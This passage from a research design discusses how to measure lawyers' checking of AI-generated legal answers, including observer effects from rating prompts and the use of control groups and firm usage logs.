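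Lawyers in the study should have the same access to case law as they do at work, or the test will underestimate how many errors they normally catch. Fox and colleagues report that people detected between about 25% and 92% of errors in published studies, depending partly on whether they had the source document. Physicians without it caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions.

### When the question prompts checking

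Asking lawyers how likely an answer is to contain a material error may prompt them to check it. A lawyer who would have pasted the answer into a memo might open the cited case instead. Lawyers give the first rating before any checking, so the measure of overestimation should be largely unaffected, but the study would record more checking than lawyers normally do. The bonus could increase checking further by giving them a reason to read more carefully.

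The researchers can measure how much asking for a rating changes checking, because the software picks ten of each lawyer's queries at random for rating but records checking for all of them. If lawyers open at least one source for 60% of the rated answers and 45% of the others, asking for a rating probably raised checking by about 15 percentage points, and 45% is the better estimate of their normal behaviour.

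Even 45% may be too high if the questions make lawyers more careful for the rest of the month. The researchers could recruit another group whose software records their checking but never asks for a rating. If that group opens a source for 35% of answers, the questions have also changed how often lawyers check unrated answers. The second group would still know someone was recording their searches, so the researchers should also compare the results with the firms' usage logs from before the study, if the firms and lawyers agree.
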